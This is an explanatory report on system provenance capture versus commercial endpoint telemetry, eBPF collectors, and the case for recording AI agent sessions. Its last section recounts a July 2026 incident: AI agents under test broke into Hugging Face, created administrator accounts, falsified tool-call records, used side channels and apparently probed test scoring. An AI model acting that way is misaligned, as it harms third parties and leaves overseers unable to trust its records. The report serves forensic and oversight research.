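There are signs of benefit in real use. SherAgent has investigated tens of thousands of alarms at an internet company. Researchers deployed a system called SysArmor at one enterprise, according to the programme for a 2026 workshop at the NDSS Symposium, a security conference. Its developers report that it detects real attacks effectively, but it combines conventional rules with two provenance-based detectors, so we can't tell from its success how much provenance contributed.

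The managers' answers therefore suggest that nobody had shown them how many more attacks provenance would stop than their existing products, or how many hours it would save. The answers count against the idea that operators doubted provenance could detect attacks. To measure the added benefit, a company would have to run provenance capture and its existing product on the same machines and count the attacks that only one of them caught.

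## Endpoint telemetry as a cheaper substitute

The existing product in such a comparison would probably be EDR, which already does part of a provenance system's job. Its sensor, the software that runs on each monitored machine, records which program started which, and many of the files and network addresses each one used. On this explanation, companies got a less complete form of provenance in a product they wanted anyway, so complete capture no longer seemed worth the extra cost.

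EDR vendors could have kept more of the event data available to them. *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (Hassan, Bates and Marino, 2020) reports that Symantec's EDR took its events from the Linux audit system and Event Tracing for Windows, and that most EDR products did much the same. Academic collectors use these sources too, but the vendors kept less of the data, which suggests that they did not think customers would pay for the rest.

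### What a sensor keeps

*How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, February 2026) compared a full system-call log with the events from Carbon Black Cloud, an EDR product that Broadcom now sells.

| Activity in a full system-call log | Carbon Black event |
|---|---|
| A process opens a file | `filemod` |
| It reads or writes the file | None |
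| It closes the file | None |
| It opens a network connection | `netconn` |
| It sends or receives data | None |
| It closes the connection | None |
| It reads or changes a setting in the Windows registry | `regmod` |
| It starts another process | `procstart` |
| It interacts with another process | `crossproc` |
| It exits | `procend` |

A program that opens a file, reads it in 10,000 pieces and closes it adds 10,002 entries to the system-call log and one to the telemetry.

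That one entry is usually enough for EDR, which mostly detects attacks by comparing events with a list of rules. One rule that Hassan and colleagues used raises an alarm when a process connects to port 3389, which Windows uses to control another machine remotely. The rule works the same way whether the process then sends one packet or a million. Liu and colleagues point out that such rules check at most whether an access happened, and ignore how often, how much data it involved and what came before it.

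Telemetry also includes details that a system-call log lacks. In Carbon Black's *Endpoint Event Schema 1.2.0*, an event can include a program's publisher, reputation and file hash, and some events contain the full text of a script. A rule can use these details to recognise a known malicious program, which read events alone would not reveal.

The schema also suggests that the table slightly understates what Carbon Black records. One sample event reports a process's last write to a file. The paid XDR add-on also reports the time of the last packet in a network session and the total bytes sent and received. These network fields are not marked as new in version 1.2.0, so they probably existed in the version Liu and colleagues examined.

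The table may also overstate what Carbon Black records about files. Carbon Black describes `filemod` as an event for file *modifications*, while Liu and colleagues treat it as covering any file a process opens. Carbon Black's older *Event Search Fields API for Enterprise EDR* gives codes for opening a file to read it, but not how often sensors report them. If a sensor reports only modifications, a thief's program could read a payroll file without producing a file event. CrowdStrike, another EDR vendor, has 58 event types for written files, such as `PDFFileWritten`, but Liu and colleagues found none for file reads.

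### Two processes and two files

Liu and colleagues use a small example to show what is lost. Process 1 opens files A and B for reading and writing, and process 2 later opens file A for reading and writing.

| Step | System-call log | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process 1 opens A | Process 1 opens A |
| 2 | Process 1 writes to A | |
| 3 | Process 1 opens B | Process 1 opens B |
| 4 | Process 1 reads B | |
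| 5 | Process 2 opens A | Process 2 opens A |
| 6 | Process 2 reads A | |

The system-call log shows that process 2 does not depend on file B. Process 1 wrote to A at step 2 and did not read B until step 4, so A could not have contained data from B when process 2 read it.

The telemetry records only the three file openings. Once process 1 has both files open, it could read B and copy the contents into A, and process 2 could then read them from A. An analyst can't rule this out, so they have to assume that process 2 may depend on B. If the sensor had also reported that process 1 last wrote to A at step 2, the analyst could have ruled it out.

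At first, the team treated each file access as happening only when the file was opened. This usually worked for forward traces but failed for backward ones. Suppose a program opens an output file at 9:00, opens and reads a secret document at 10:00, and copies it into the output file at 10:05. A backward trace from the output file would miss the document, because the document was opened after the output file.

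Liu and colleagues therefore assume that data can flow at any time from the opening until the process exits, or indefinitely if the telemetry contains no exit. They argue that the resulting graph includes every flow in the full graph, along with some false ones. This holds only if the sensor reports every opening, and the team did not record system calls on the same machines to check. The approach also causes problems for detectors that process events in chronological order, because a flow may happen long after the event that made it possible.

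### Why Windows makes tracing harder

Liu and colleagues cite figures from May 2025 that put Windows on 70% of workstations and Linux on 4%. They found that their methods worked much less well on Windows.

One reason is that Windows does much of its work in ordinary processes called services, whereas Linux does the equivalent work inside the kernel. The graph doesn't link unrelated Linux programs just because they both use the kernel. But it shows a Windows program's use of a service as communication between processes, so a service used by two programs seems to pass data from one to the other. The Windows antivirus engine communicates with every process, so it can make almost any two programs look related.

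Configuration settings add more clutter on Windows, which keeps many of them in the registry, a shared database where each access can produce an event. A Linux program typically holds its settings in its own memory, where a collector doesn't record them. File and registry names also often contain random strings, which makes it harder for software to recognise that two machines are doing the same thing.

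The table compares one Linux server with five Windows machines from the team's experiment.

| Connections in the graph | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Processes linked to the most connected process | 507 | Over 1,900 |
| Processes linked to the ten most connected, in total | Under 600 | Over 13,000 |
| Files and settings linked to the most connected process | Under 8,000 | Over 290,000 |
| Files and settings linked to the median process | 0 | 7 |

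Pooling five Windows machines makes an extreme Windows value more likely, which inflates the difference between the highest figures but not the difference between the medians.

### Tracing a simulated attack

The experiment ran for three weeks in April and May 2024. Four graduate students did their normal work on Windows workstations, which connected to a Linux file server and a Windows server that handled logins. Another student then carried out an attack modelled on those of the Carbanak hacking group, starting on one workstation on 30 April and reaching the last on 10 May.

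For each machine, the team traced forward from the address the attack came from and backward from its effects, then kept whatever appeared in both traces. They simplified the Windows graphs with four rules of thumb:

- Ignore 80 Windows services that the team had checked by hand. A service qualified if its exchanges with different programs were independent and it did not pass data on to files or the network.
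- For services that do pass data on, such as the file manager `explorer.exe`, link only inputs and outputs that occur within two seconds of each other.
- Merge files and registry settings with similar names and locations into one node.
- Remove any file or setting that only one process used.

| Machine | Nodes before | Edges before | Nodes after | Edges after | Reduction in edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
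| Linux file server | 33 | 53 | – | – | – |
| Windows login server | 3,173 | 6,360 | 248 | 478 | 92.5% |
| Workstation 1 | 6,597 | 12,930 | 159 | 316 | 97.6% |
| Workstation 2 | 5,755 | 11,210 | 130 | 249 | 97.8% |
| Workstation 3 | 24,124 | 47,793 | 527 | 1,154 | 97.6% |
| Workstation 4 | 6,083 | 11,258 | 436 | 999 | 91.1% |

No single rule for shrinking the graphs worked well on every machine. Ignoring services cut the login server's graph from 3,173 nodes to 531, but cut workstation 1's graph only from 6,597 to 6,246. Removing files and settings used by only one process cut workstation 1's graph to 1,015 nodes.

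The team checked that every step of the attack was still present and connected in the simplified graphs. This is good evidence that an analyst can trace an attack through commercial telemetry, but the Windows graphs are still too large. The smallest has 130 nodes, well over the 50-node limit that Dong and colleagues drew from their questionnaire. The Linux graph is within that limit without simplification.

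The 91% to 98% reductions come from one simulated campaign and one EDR product, and the team developed and tested the rules on much the same data. Other companies run different software, so the two-second window might cut real links on a slower or busier machine. Someone would also have to recheck the list of services when Microsoft changed them. VMware, which used to sell Carbon Black, helped fund the work.

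The last rule could also hide which files an intruder opened, the information a victim most wants. If the intruder's program was the only process in the trace that opened a payroll file, the rule would remove that file from the graph, though an analyst could still see how the intruder got in.

### RapSheet

Hassan and colleagues had already added provenance to a commercial EDR product in 2020. They built their system, RapSheet, in response to the number of false alarms. In one week, Symantec's EDR raised 58,096 alarms on 34 machines that a product development team used for its normal work. Only 1,104, or 1.9%, came from attacks staged by Symantec's testers.

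RapSheet groups related alarms and ranks the groups in four steps:

1. It builds a provenance graph from the telemetry and marks the events that raised alarms.
2. It looks for alarms with no earlier alarm among their possible causes, since each of these might be the start of an attack.
3. It traces forward from each one and drops any branch that contains no further alarms.
4. It puts the remaining alarms in order of time and scores the group by how closely they follow the usual stages of an attack.

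Each alarm gets a score of up to 15, twice its severity plus its likelihood of success, each rated from one to five. RapSheet finds the longest series of alarms in the expected order and multiplies their scores. Suppose a group has four alarms, each scoring 9, for running a program, evading defences, exploring the network and moving to another machine. The group scores 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561 in that order, but only 9 in reverse, because no two alarms then follow the expected sequence.

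RapSheet sorted the alarms into 681 groups, five of which were real attacks. A threshold low enough to keep all five removed 97.8% of the false groups, which left an analyst with about 20 groups to check. However, the team chose that threshold knowing which groups were real, while a company would have to set one before it knew what the next attack looked like. Three of the five attacks also came from repeated runs of one simulation.

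RapSheet also reduced storage by discarding parts of the graph that no alarm led to, unless they involved a process that was still running and could trigger one later. This removed 63% of edges on average and up to 87% on some machines. At the average rate, the same disk space would hold 2.7 times as much history. The method relies on the EDR product detecting the early stages of an attack. If the product misses the intruder's first step, RapSheet may delete the events that connect that step to a later alarm.

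Symantec's telemetry didn't include the messages that Windows components send each other. Without them, the graphs of some attacks broke into disconnected pieces, so the team had to record the messages separately. Six years later, the team working with Carbon Black instead had too many links between processes.

### What commercial products show and keep

Several EDR products now give analysts some form of causal graph. Palo Alto Networks' *Causality View* (2024) describes a screen that shows the whole chain of processes leading to an alarm, with details about each. VMware's *Carbon Black EDR User Guide* lists an interactive process tree and a timeline of events. CrowdStrike offered process chains by 2020, according to Hassan and colleagues.

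A process tree shows which program started which, but not how data moved between them through files. In the Python script case from the SherAgent study, the program that downloaded the script had not started Python, so a process tree would not list it among Python's ancestors. Hassan and colleagues similarly criticized CrowdStrike's chains for leaving out flows through files and the registry.

VMware has described a research project to build provenance graphs from EDR events. Its reason was that rule-based products don't always look closely enough at the events around an alarm.

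Most vendors keep this data for a month or so in a form that analysts can search.

| Product | How long the data is available |
|---|---|
| Carbon Black Cloud Enterprise EDR | 30 days |
| Carbon Black Cloud Endpoint Standard | 180 days for events linked to an alarm, otherwise 30 |
| Carbon Black Hosted EDR | Usually 30 days, but possibly less for very active machines |
| Microsoft Defender for Endpoint | 180 days, but only 30 in the main query tool |
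| Palo Alto Networks Cortex XDR | Depends on the licence |
| Symantec EDR, in 2020 | 1 GB on each machine by default, enough for a few days to a week |

The first two rows come from Broadcom's *Carbon Black Cloud* and the third from its *Hosted EDR*, which says that busy machines may need more filtering to keep 30 days of events. Customers can often pay for longer storage or copy the data elsewhere, but they have to arrange it in advance. Broadcom's *What data is included in the "extended data retention" configuration?* warns that extended retention isn't retroactive, and Microsoft says the same about its service for streaming data out.

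Broadcom advises against keeping more than 30 days of events in its server product because this can slow the system. An analyst who opens an older alert may get an error page because the server has deleted or archived the related events, according to Broadcom's *Selecting an Event From the Alerts Page Results in a 404 Page*.

The simulated Carbanak attack lasted 11 days, so the 30-day store would still have held its whole history for an analyst who started work soon afterwards. Hassan and colleagues note that real intruders can stay hidden for weeks or months. By the time someone notices them, the store may no longer show how they got in.

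### When reads and writes matter

A record of process launches, opened files and network connections is probably enough to investigate most alarms. An analyst usually wants to know what started a suspicious program, which addresses it contacted and whether it ran on other machines. Recording every read and write would add little to those answers.

The missing events matter more when a company has to work out which data an intruder took. Suppose a malicious program opens 500 customer files and then sends data to an outside address. If the telemetry records only that the files were opened, the company may have to treat all 500 customers as victims. A system-call log might show that the program read only 20 of the files before it last sent anything, so the company could rule out the other 480. The log still wouldn't show which of the 20 the program sent, because system calls don't reveal what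 happens to data inside a process.

A sensor could probably provide much of this benefit without recording each read and write. For each file a program used, it could report the times of the first and last read and write and the total amount of data. The program that read a file in 10,000 pieces would then produce two entries, one for the opening and one for the summary, instead of 10,002. Carbon Black's last-write events and XDR session totals already do part of this. A summary would lose the exact order of events between the first and last, which matters when a program alternates between reading secret files and sending data.

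Complete logs also allow better analysis. DepImpact and some other tracing methods use the pattern of individual reads and writes to decide which links matter, and Liu and colleagues say these methods don't work on EDR telemetry. Analysts may therefore have to check more links by hand, which would offset part of the saving from a smaller record.

The substitution explanation fits security teams fairly well. They could already answer most of their questions with endpoint telemetry, so the full cost of whole-system capture would have bought them answers only to the few that remained. But there is little evidence that buyers made this comparison. The managers Dong and colleagues interviewed were choosing between kinds of EDR, and a vendor can build either kind on reduced telemetry. None of them described considering complete capture and deciding telemetry was good enough.

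Endpoint telemetry also does little to explain the low adoption of provenance capture outside security. EDR doesn't keep old versions of files, and it would have deleted the relevant events long before a scientist tried to reproduce a two-year-old figure.

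## Whether adoption followed when obstacles were removed

If custom kernels and slow collectors had kept operators away, adoption should have risen once those problems eased. eBPF offers a rough test because it lets an administrator load a collector into a distribution's stock kernel. Operators adopted eBPF, but mainly for tools that check selected events against rules.

### How an eBPF collector works

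An eBPF collector has one part inside the kernel and another outside it:

1. A developer writes a small program in a restricted form of C and compiles it into bytecode, which the kernel can check and translate.
2. When an administrator loads the program, the kernel rejects it if it might never finish or might read memory outside its bounds.
3. The program attaches to a hook, such as the point where the `openat` system call begins. Whenever a process reaches that point, the program runs and copies details such as the file name into a record.
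4. The program puts the record into a ring buffer, a fixed-size area of memory. An ordinary program outside the kernel reads the buffer and saves the records or sends them on.

This removes the need to patch the kernel, and the checks make it hard for a faulty collector to crash the machine. It also avoids the slow channel that delivers records to auditd. But the collector still does some work at every event, and if the reader falls behind, the buffer fills and the collector loses records. Analysts also still have just as many events to interpret.

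Some eBPF collectors still needed a custom kernel. ProvBPF, a 2021 system from the CamFlow group, relied on a kernel patch that let programs attach to a single container. Linux 6.0 later added a similar feature. Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024) found in *eAudit* that Ubuntu users would have to rebuild their kernel before eBPF programs could use its LSM hooks. They attached their own collector to system-call tracepoints instead, which most distributions enable by default. With tracepoints, however, a malicious program can still change a file name after the collector has read it.

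### A faster collector

Sekar and his colleagues first tested existing collectors on a two-core laptop processor. auditd recorded every event, but only by slowing Postmark, the mail-server test, about eightfold. The other collectors didn't hold the test back, and dropped events they couldn't process. CamFlow lost about two-thirds of the Postmark events it should have recorded, and recorded them all only after the team slowed the test 16-fold.

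The team's own collector, eAudit, loses far less time handing records over. On a 12-core machine, putting one message on the ring buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the reader took 2.9. A collector that did both for every system call would spend 3.7 microseconds on each, so it could handle at most about 270,000 calls a second. eAudit first gathers 100 records in a small cache for each core, then puts them on the buffer as one message, and it wakes the reader only once every eight messages. The handover then takes

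0.8/100 + 2.9/800 ≈ 0.012 microseconds per call.

Batching has a security cost, because an intruder who takes over the machine can delete records that are still in memory. With *N* cores, *p* records per message and a wake-up every *w* messages, up to (*N* + *w*) × *p* records may be waiting. For 12 cores and eAudit's default settings, that is 2,000. Raising *w* saves processor time but exposes more records. The team chose to minimise the handover time multiplied by the number of waiting records, which gives

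*w* = √(*N* × wake-up time / queuing time),

or about 7 on the 12-core machine. The result hardly changes between 5 and 10, so they set the default at 8. eAudit also sends some records immediately, such as those for starting a program or changing a process's privileges. In tests on 12 cores, about 1,000 records were waiting on average, compared with 188,000 for Sysdig, and only about six of the 1,000 were of the more important kinds.

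The table shows how much processor time each collector used, as a percentage of the time used by the test program.

| Collector | Postmark | Repeatedly starting a small program |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | 4% | 5% |
| CamFlow | 50% | 39% |
| Sysdig | 65% | 57% |
| Tracee | 270% | 184% |
| Tetragon | 694% | 615% |
| auditd | 900% | 118% |

CamFlow's figures are too low because it was dropping events. Machado and colleagues (2025) also warn that eBPF tools in general can appear efficient because they are losing data. eAudit lost nothing in any of seven tests, including one that made about 17 million system calls a second. Sysdig lost over 95% of events in its worst case, and Tracee and Tetragon each lost about 90% on Postmark.

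The 4% and 5% figures understate how much programs slowed down. Average running time rose by about 18% across all seven tests. Without the three tests designed to issue system calls as fast as possible, it rose by 5.8%, still above the 3% that security managers wanted.

Houssel and colleagues, who did not help build eAudit, also found that it lost no events. They measured extra processor time of 5.9% for web connections and 12% for writing files. In the same study, ConProv, an eBPF collector that builds a graph as it records, lost more than 97% of its events. So eBPF alone does not prevent losses, and eAudit avoids them partly by leaving the graph to be built later.

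Work on eBPF collectors has continued since then. Improv builds on eAudit and adds little to its overhead. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents Nitro, which uses cryptography to detect tampering with the log. One version of Nitro reduces overhead by discarding some of the log inside the kernel.

eAudit also makes storage much cheaper. Its records averaged 17 bytes on Postmark, compared with 175 for Sysdig and 850 for auditd. At 17 bytes each, the 6.5 million daily events in DARPA-Trace would take up about 110 MB instead of 5.6 GB. That is close to the 100 MB that the most generous managers would accept, and ordinary compression shrank eAudit's Postmark log to a third of its size. However, there would still be 6.5 million events a day to turn into a graph and search.

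### What operators deployed

Falco is the best-known of the eBPF security tools. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) calls it the canonical open-source rule engine on Linux and counts about 100 rules in its default set. A typical Falco rule raises an alarm when a program starts from `/tmp`, a directory for temporary files. Tetragon also works from rules that the operator writes, and can block an operation as well as report it.

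*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes an attack that such rules handle badly. An intruder reads an SSH private key, uses it to log in to another machine, and runs a command there. Many legitimate programs do each of these things, so only the sequence is suspicious. According to Galletta, Falco raises alarms on individual events and leaves multi-step detection to other software, while Tetragon's filters can examine only the current event.

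Based on these descriptions, neither tool stores a causal graph or lets an analyst query one. Houssel and colleagues likewise contrast Tetragon, Sysdig and Tracee with systems that build graphs over long periods. Tetragon's records include details of the parent process, so an analyst could use them to work out part of the process tree, but not how data passed through files. Organisations can also send the events to another product that links them, though it is unclear how many do.

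The attack rules in Falco and Tracee don't need many of the events that make whole-system capture so demanding. According to Houssel and colleagues, Falco's rules refer to 41 system calls, but not to `read` or `write`. Tracee's refer to 19, including `write` but not `read`. Opening, reading, writing and closing files account for the overwhelming majority of system calls, according to Sekar and colleagues. A tool that ignores most of these calls avoids most of the work but loses much of the evidence of where data went.

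Galletta's own system, BPFence, shows that a tool can keep some history without building a graph. For the SSH attack, it records whether each process has read a private key and whether it has since tried to connect by SSH. If a process has done both, BPFence kills it when it tries to start another program. But Galletta assumes that the intruder won't spread these steps over several processes. A provenance graph could still connect the steps if they were spread out, because it records which process started which.

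Commercial vendors have adopted eBPF too. Microsoft uses an eBPF sensor in Defender for Endpoint on Linux, and stopped supporting auditd as an additional source of events from version 101.2408.0000. Microsoft says eBPF improves performance and stability and reduces the overhead of monitoring file opens and reads.

### SysArmor

SysArmor is an attempt to put provenance-based detection into an EDR system. *SYSARMOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, February 2026) describes a trial at the Third Research Institute of China's Ministry of Public Security. The trial covered one machine for one week, during which the institute's own testers staged a three-day attack.

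The team knew of eAudit but collected events with auditd because it is already part of Linux and needs no additional kernel module. They limited the load by recording only selected events, such as program launches, file operations, network connections and privilege changes. They say the effect on the monitored machine was minimal but give no measurement.

auditd produced about 30 million records in the week, which SysArmor converted into 8.2 million events. SysArmor then checked the events in two ways at once. One part applied rules adapted from Falco. The other used NodLink to find suspicious parts of the provenance graph and a second program, KnowHow, to match them to known attack techniques.

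Provenance researchers designed SysArmor as a product for companies, and even they chose to delete most of the history within a week. SysArmor keeps raw records for three days, converted events for seven and alarms for 30. Its databases hold alarms and settings, not the full history. An analyst who opened a two-week-old alarm could see the graph attached to it but could not trace further back.

#### Detection

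The rules raised 38,588 alarms, all but 124 of them from seven rules. The graph-based part reported the staged attack as a single alarm, which appeared on the first day and grew as the attack continued. By the end, its graph had 1,982 edges and 201 nodes, about four times as many nodes as security managers wanted to read.

One alarm is easier to handle than 38,588, but an operator could group repeated alarms from the same rule. Li, Jin and colleagues don't say how many of the rule alarms came from the attack, or whether the rules missed any of it. They argue that the intruder's disguised commands would evade fixed rules, yet their own rules fired thousands of times on suspicious programs and on changes to scheduled tasks. The trial ran both methods on the same machine, as a fair test of the graph's added benefit requires, but the results don't show what the graph could detect that the rules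 couldn't.

The developers were also evaluating their own work. Several had helped create NodLink and KnowHow, and some had worked on the study of security managers by Dong and colleagues. An outside team might have chosen a harder attack or counted false alarms over a longer period.

#### Throughput

To measure how much data the server could handle, the team replayed the recorded events as fast as possible.

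| Detection methods running | Events per second |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 12,547 |
| Graph-based detection only | 12,208 |
| Both | 9,003 |

They estimate that the monitored machine produced 57 events a second on average, so one 32-core server could handle more than 150 such machines. They extrapolated this from one machine's data, but real machines have busy periods, and 150 different machines would give the graph-based detector far more varied activity to learn. The graph-based part's memory use settled at about 4.8 GB during the test, and the team did not measure how it grows with more machines.

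#### Lessons from the trial

The slowest part of SysArmor was converting auditd's raw records into usable events, rather than detection. The team had not optimized this step and expects to improve it. The result also shows that eAudit's low overhead leaves out the work of interpreting records. A collector that writes plain records leaves that work to another machine, which also costs money.

The institute's analysts found that false alarms increased whenever the monitored machine's main work changed. The results section gives no false-alarm figures for the graph-based part, so readers can't tell how serious this was. The analysts say existing provenance-based detectors can't update continuously as normal behaviour changes.

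The analysts also wanted more help deciding what to do after an alarm. They could see what had happened from the graph and the attack technique names, but not which account to lock or which program to remove.

### What eBPF changed

The popularity of Tetragon and similar tools suggests that kernel patches had been a barrier to recording events in the kernel. But removing the need for patches was not enough to bring whole-system capture into general use or to ensure that research collectors were maintained. Houssel and colleagues list eAudit and ConProv as unmaintained, although neither needs a patched kernel. Some of eAudit's developers have since built Improv on it, so its code is still in use in their laboratory. Research groups evidently have other reasons to stop maintaining a collector after publishing a paper on it, including how they get their funding.

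The evidence on overhead is mixed. Microsoft's change of sensor suggests that vendors will replace a collector to reduce overhead. eAudit shows that some of the overhead came from inefficient design rather than from complete recording itself. But eAudit still slows many programs by more than managers said they would accept, so operators have not yet had the chance to accept or refuse complete capture with overhead they considered reasonable.

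eBPF does nothing to make graphs easier to read, to prove that they catch more attacks, or to make endpoint telemetry less adequate. If any of these was the main obstacle, operators would have done roughly what they did, which was to adopt the new way of collecting events and use it to run rules. Their choice therefore can't show which of the three mattered most. The SysArmor trial offers a small clue, since the analysts' reported complaints were about false alarms and what to do next, not about missing events.

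### Whether adoption is only slow

It may be too early to judge whether adoption followed. Whole-system provenance is about twenty years old, but a collector that needs no kernel patch and keeps every event under heavy load has existed only since 2024. Improv, which corrects many of the errors in the resulting graphs, appeared in 2026. Companies also replace kernels slowly. Some machines still run Linux versions older than 6.0, which can't attach collectors to single containers without a patch. Long-term support for the last of these versions, 5.10 and 5.15, ends in December 2026.

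There are also signs of commercial interest. NDSS's *PRISM 2026 Accepted Papers* (2026) lists a best-paper award named after Palo Alto Networks, which sells EDR. Improv won, and the runner-up was the study of tracing attacks through Carbon Black's telemetry. However, sponsoring a prize commits a company to very little.

Time alone may not explain the difference in adoption. Tetragon dates from 2022, and by 2026 Houssel and colleagues counted it among the widely adopted tools. It had strong industrial support, which eAudit lacks, so the difference may reflect that support more than demand for graphs.

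The next few years should help to separate the two readings:

| What to watch | If adoption is only slow | If other obstacles remain |
|---|---|---|
| Events recorded by commercial sensors | More reads and writes as collection gets cheaper | Still a small selection |
| Retention of full event data | Longer at the standard price | Still about a month |
| Trials like SysArmor's | Organisations extend them to more machines | They end when the researchers leave |
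| Research collectors | Companies or Linux distributions take over maintenance | Only the original developers maintain them, if anyone does |
| Capture limited to single containers | Increases after older kernels lose support | Stays rare |

A direct experiment would be more convincing. A vendor could offer complete capture as an optional setting to customers who already run its eBPF sensor, with overhead below 3% and no extra charge. After a year, it could count how many customers kept the setting on and how often their analysts opened records that the normal sensor would have discarded. If most customers kept it on and used those records, overhead, price and unfamiliarity would look like the main reasons for low adoption. If they kept it on but rarely opened the records, the vendor could give some of them better search tools and see whether use increased.

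## The case that AI agents justify whole-system capture

Most of the evidence so far comes from machines where people, or programs they had written in advance, chose the commands to run. On a growing number of machines, a language model acting as an AI agent chooses them, often for hundreds of steps without anyone checking each one.

Agents strengthen the case for capture because someone may later have to establish what they changed. They can run commands faster than a person can read them, and those commands start other programs whose effects the agent's own log may not show. Agents also make recording easier to limit, since the work starts from a known process and often stays on one temporary machine. A company that runs agents may bear the damage they do, which gives it a reason to pay for records. The security managers in the study by Dong and colleagues did not have that reason.

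### One command, many effects

The software that runs an agent usually keeps an agent trace, a log of the prompts, the model's outputs and the tool calls. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent runs the project's build script, `./build.sh`. The script installs a library, which has its own setup script.

| Event | In the agent trace? | In a whole-system record? |
|---|---|---|
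| The developer asks for the fix | Yes | No |
| The agent runs `./build.sh` | Yes | Yes |
| The build script starts a package installer | Only if it prints a message | Yes |
| The installer connects to a server and saves the library | Only if it prints a message | Yes |
| The library's setup script reads the developer's SSH settings | No | Yes |
| The setup script writes a file called `.git/hooks/pre-commit` | No | Yes |
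| The build prints "Build succeeded" | Yes | Only that it wrote some output |

Git runs the `pre-commit` file whenever the developer commits code. The library's code could therefore run under the developer's account the next day, after the agent has finished. Git doesn't list changes to `.git/hooks`, so a developer reviewing the agent's edits would not see the new file.

If the developer later noticed the file, a backward trace would lead from it to the setup script, the library, the server that supplied the library and the agent's command. Comparing copies of the disk from before and after the session would find the file with less overhead, but would not show which program wrote it or whether the SSH settings had left the machine.

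### Records from the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three organisations have since described the records they used to work out what happened.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on a sandbox the agents had used. The last action was on 13 July. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

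OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes an investigation based on security alerts, the preserved storage of an internal server, and files from an outside account that the agents had used. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted the company. Hugging Face had already found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server, which helped the two companies establish that they were investigating the same incident.

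OpenAI could reconstruct a timeline with many events dated to the minute, and it counted 41 Hugging Face server workers on which agents had run code. It was less certain about some possible effects. For instance, it found no evidence that any other job had run a software image that an agent had substituted, but that doesn't prove that none had.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the gaps. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. They had access to about 1,300 agent traces, including the models' reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on a shared message board.

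| Problem with the records | What the team could establish | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The traces had no times for individual actions | Approximate times, which the team checked against exact times for 20 tool calls | The exact time of most actions |
| Most traces lacked some activity, partly because containers had reset | The traces covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board | What the rest contained, and how many traces had ended early |
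| Over 7% of traces contained false records of tool calls | The false records that the team found were small tests and easy to spot | Whether anyone had missed subtler ones |
| Agents also exchanged messages elsewhere | The other channels probably carried a small minority of the messages | What many of those messages said |

The team also had trouble getting the right traces. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for known signs of the intrusion. It later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. A broader search for agents that had used the message board produced most of the remaining traces. This supports keeping records of every session, because an investigator may not know at first which sessions matter.

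The false tool-call records are a reason to want a second record that doesn't depend on the agent's own software. OpenAI's account is more reassuring than METR's. It says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, though the two organisations may be describing different logs. A record from the kernel would be independent only while the kernel was secure, and OpenAI reports that agents gained full control of some machines.

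Neither investigation tested whether whole-system provenance would have filled these gaps. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well safeguards had worked. Missing records also appear to have been only part of the problem. After a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to the right test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

The investigators already had more material than they could read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. A record of every file and connection would have added to the material, though it might also have helped to check the claims in the traces.

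A whole-system record also would not explain why an agent acted as it did. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal test answers. METR had access to the models' reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI could read the reasoning too, but its explanation is closer to Hugging Face's.

OpenAI plans to add more host-level sensors, which suggests it wants to know more about what happens on its machines. But it puts much of its effort into monitoring the models' reasoning and actions. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

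### Recording one session at a time

Earlier whole-system collectors had to run from start-up to shutdown because nobody knew when an intrusion would begin. An agent session has a known beginning, so the operator can create a fresh container or virtual machine, start the collector and then the agent, and stop recording when the work is finished.

Starting the collector first avoids the unidentified files and processes that Kimm and colleagues found in the DARPA recordings. A fresh machine also has little unrelated activity, so a trace is less likely to include it. The operator can store the record with the code the session produced and delete both together, whereas endpoint telemetry usually expires after about a month.

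Limiting the record to a session also loses less information than tracking a single sensitive file, which can miss how a malicious script arrived. An agent normally downloads such a script during the session, so the record includes the download. But if a malicious file was already on the disk, the record would show that the agent read it, not where it came from.

The operator still has to decide what belongs to the session. One option is to record the agent's process and its descendants, meaning every process it starts, every process those start, and so on. This misses work that the agent hands to a program that is already running. For example, `docker build` passes the job to the Docker service, which starts the build processes itself. Those processes are not descendants of the agent, so the record would contain the request but not the build.

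Recording everything inside the agent's virtual machine would include the build, provided the Docker service also runs there. This is whole-system capture of a single virtual machine, so it keeps the completeness that distinguishes provenance capture from ordinary telemetry without requiring the operator to record the company's other machines.

Capture works less well when an agent's effects leave the machine. An agent may upload code to a shared repository, change a cloud database or schedule a job on another service for the following week. The session's record would show a network connection and perhaps little else. In the July incident, about 1,200 agents used the message board, so the record of any one session would have contained only that agent's part.

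### Who would pay, and how much

The security managers compared products on operating cost because they could not observe the loss from attacks. A company whose own agent has caused damage can see at least part of the loss, since it has to clean up.

After the July incident, OpenAI disabled 311 software repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. It also reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began a full rebuild of a cluster, a database and storage systems. Later it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. OpenAI doesn't say how much this work cost or whether better records would have made any of it unnecessary.

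Most losses will be much smaller. A developer who can't tell what an agent session changed may throw the work away and start again, losing an hour or two. If this happens often, a company could measure the benefit of provenance by counting the hours it saves, without waiting for a rare attack.

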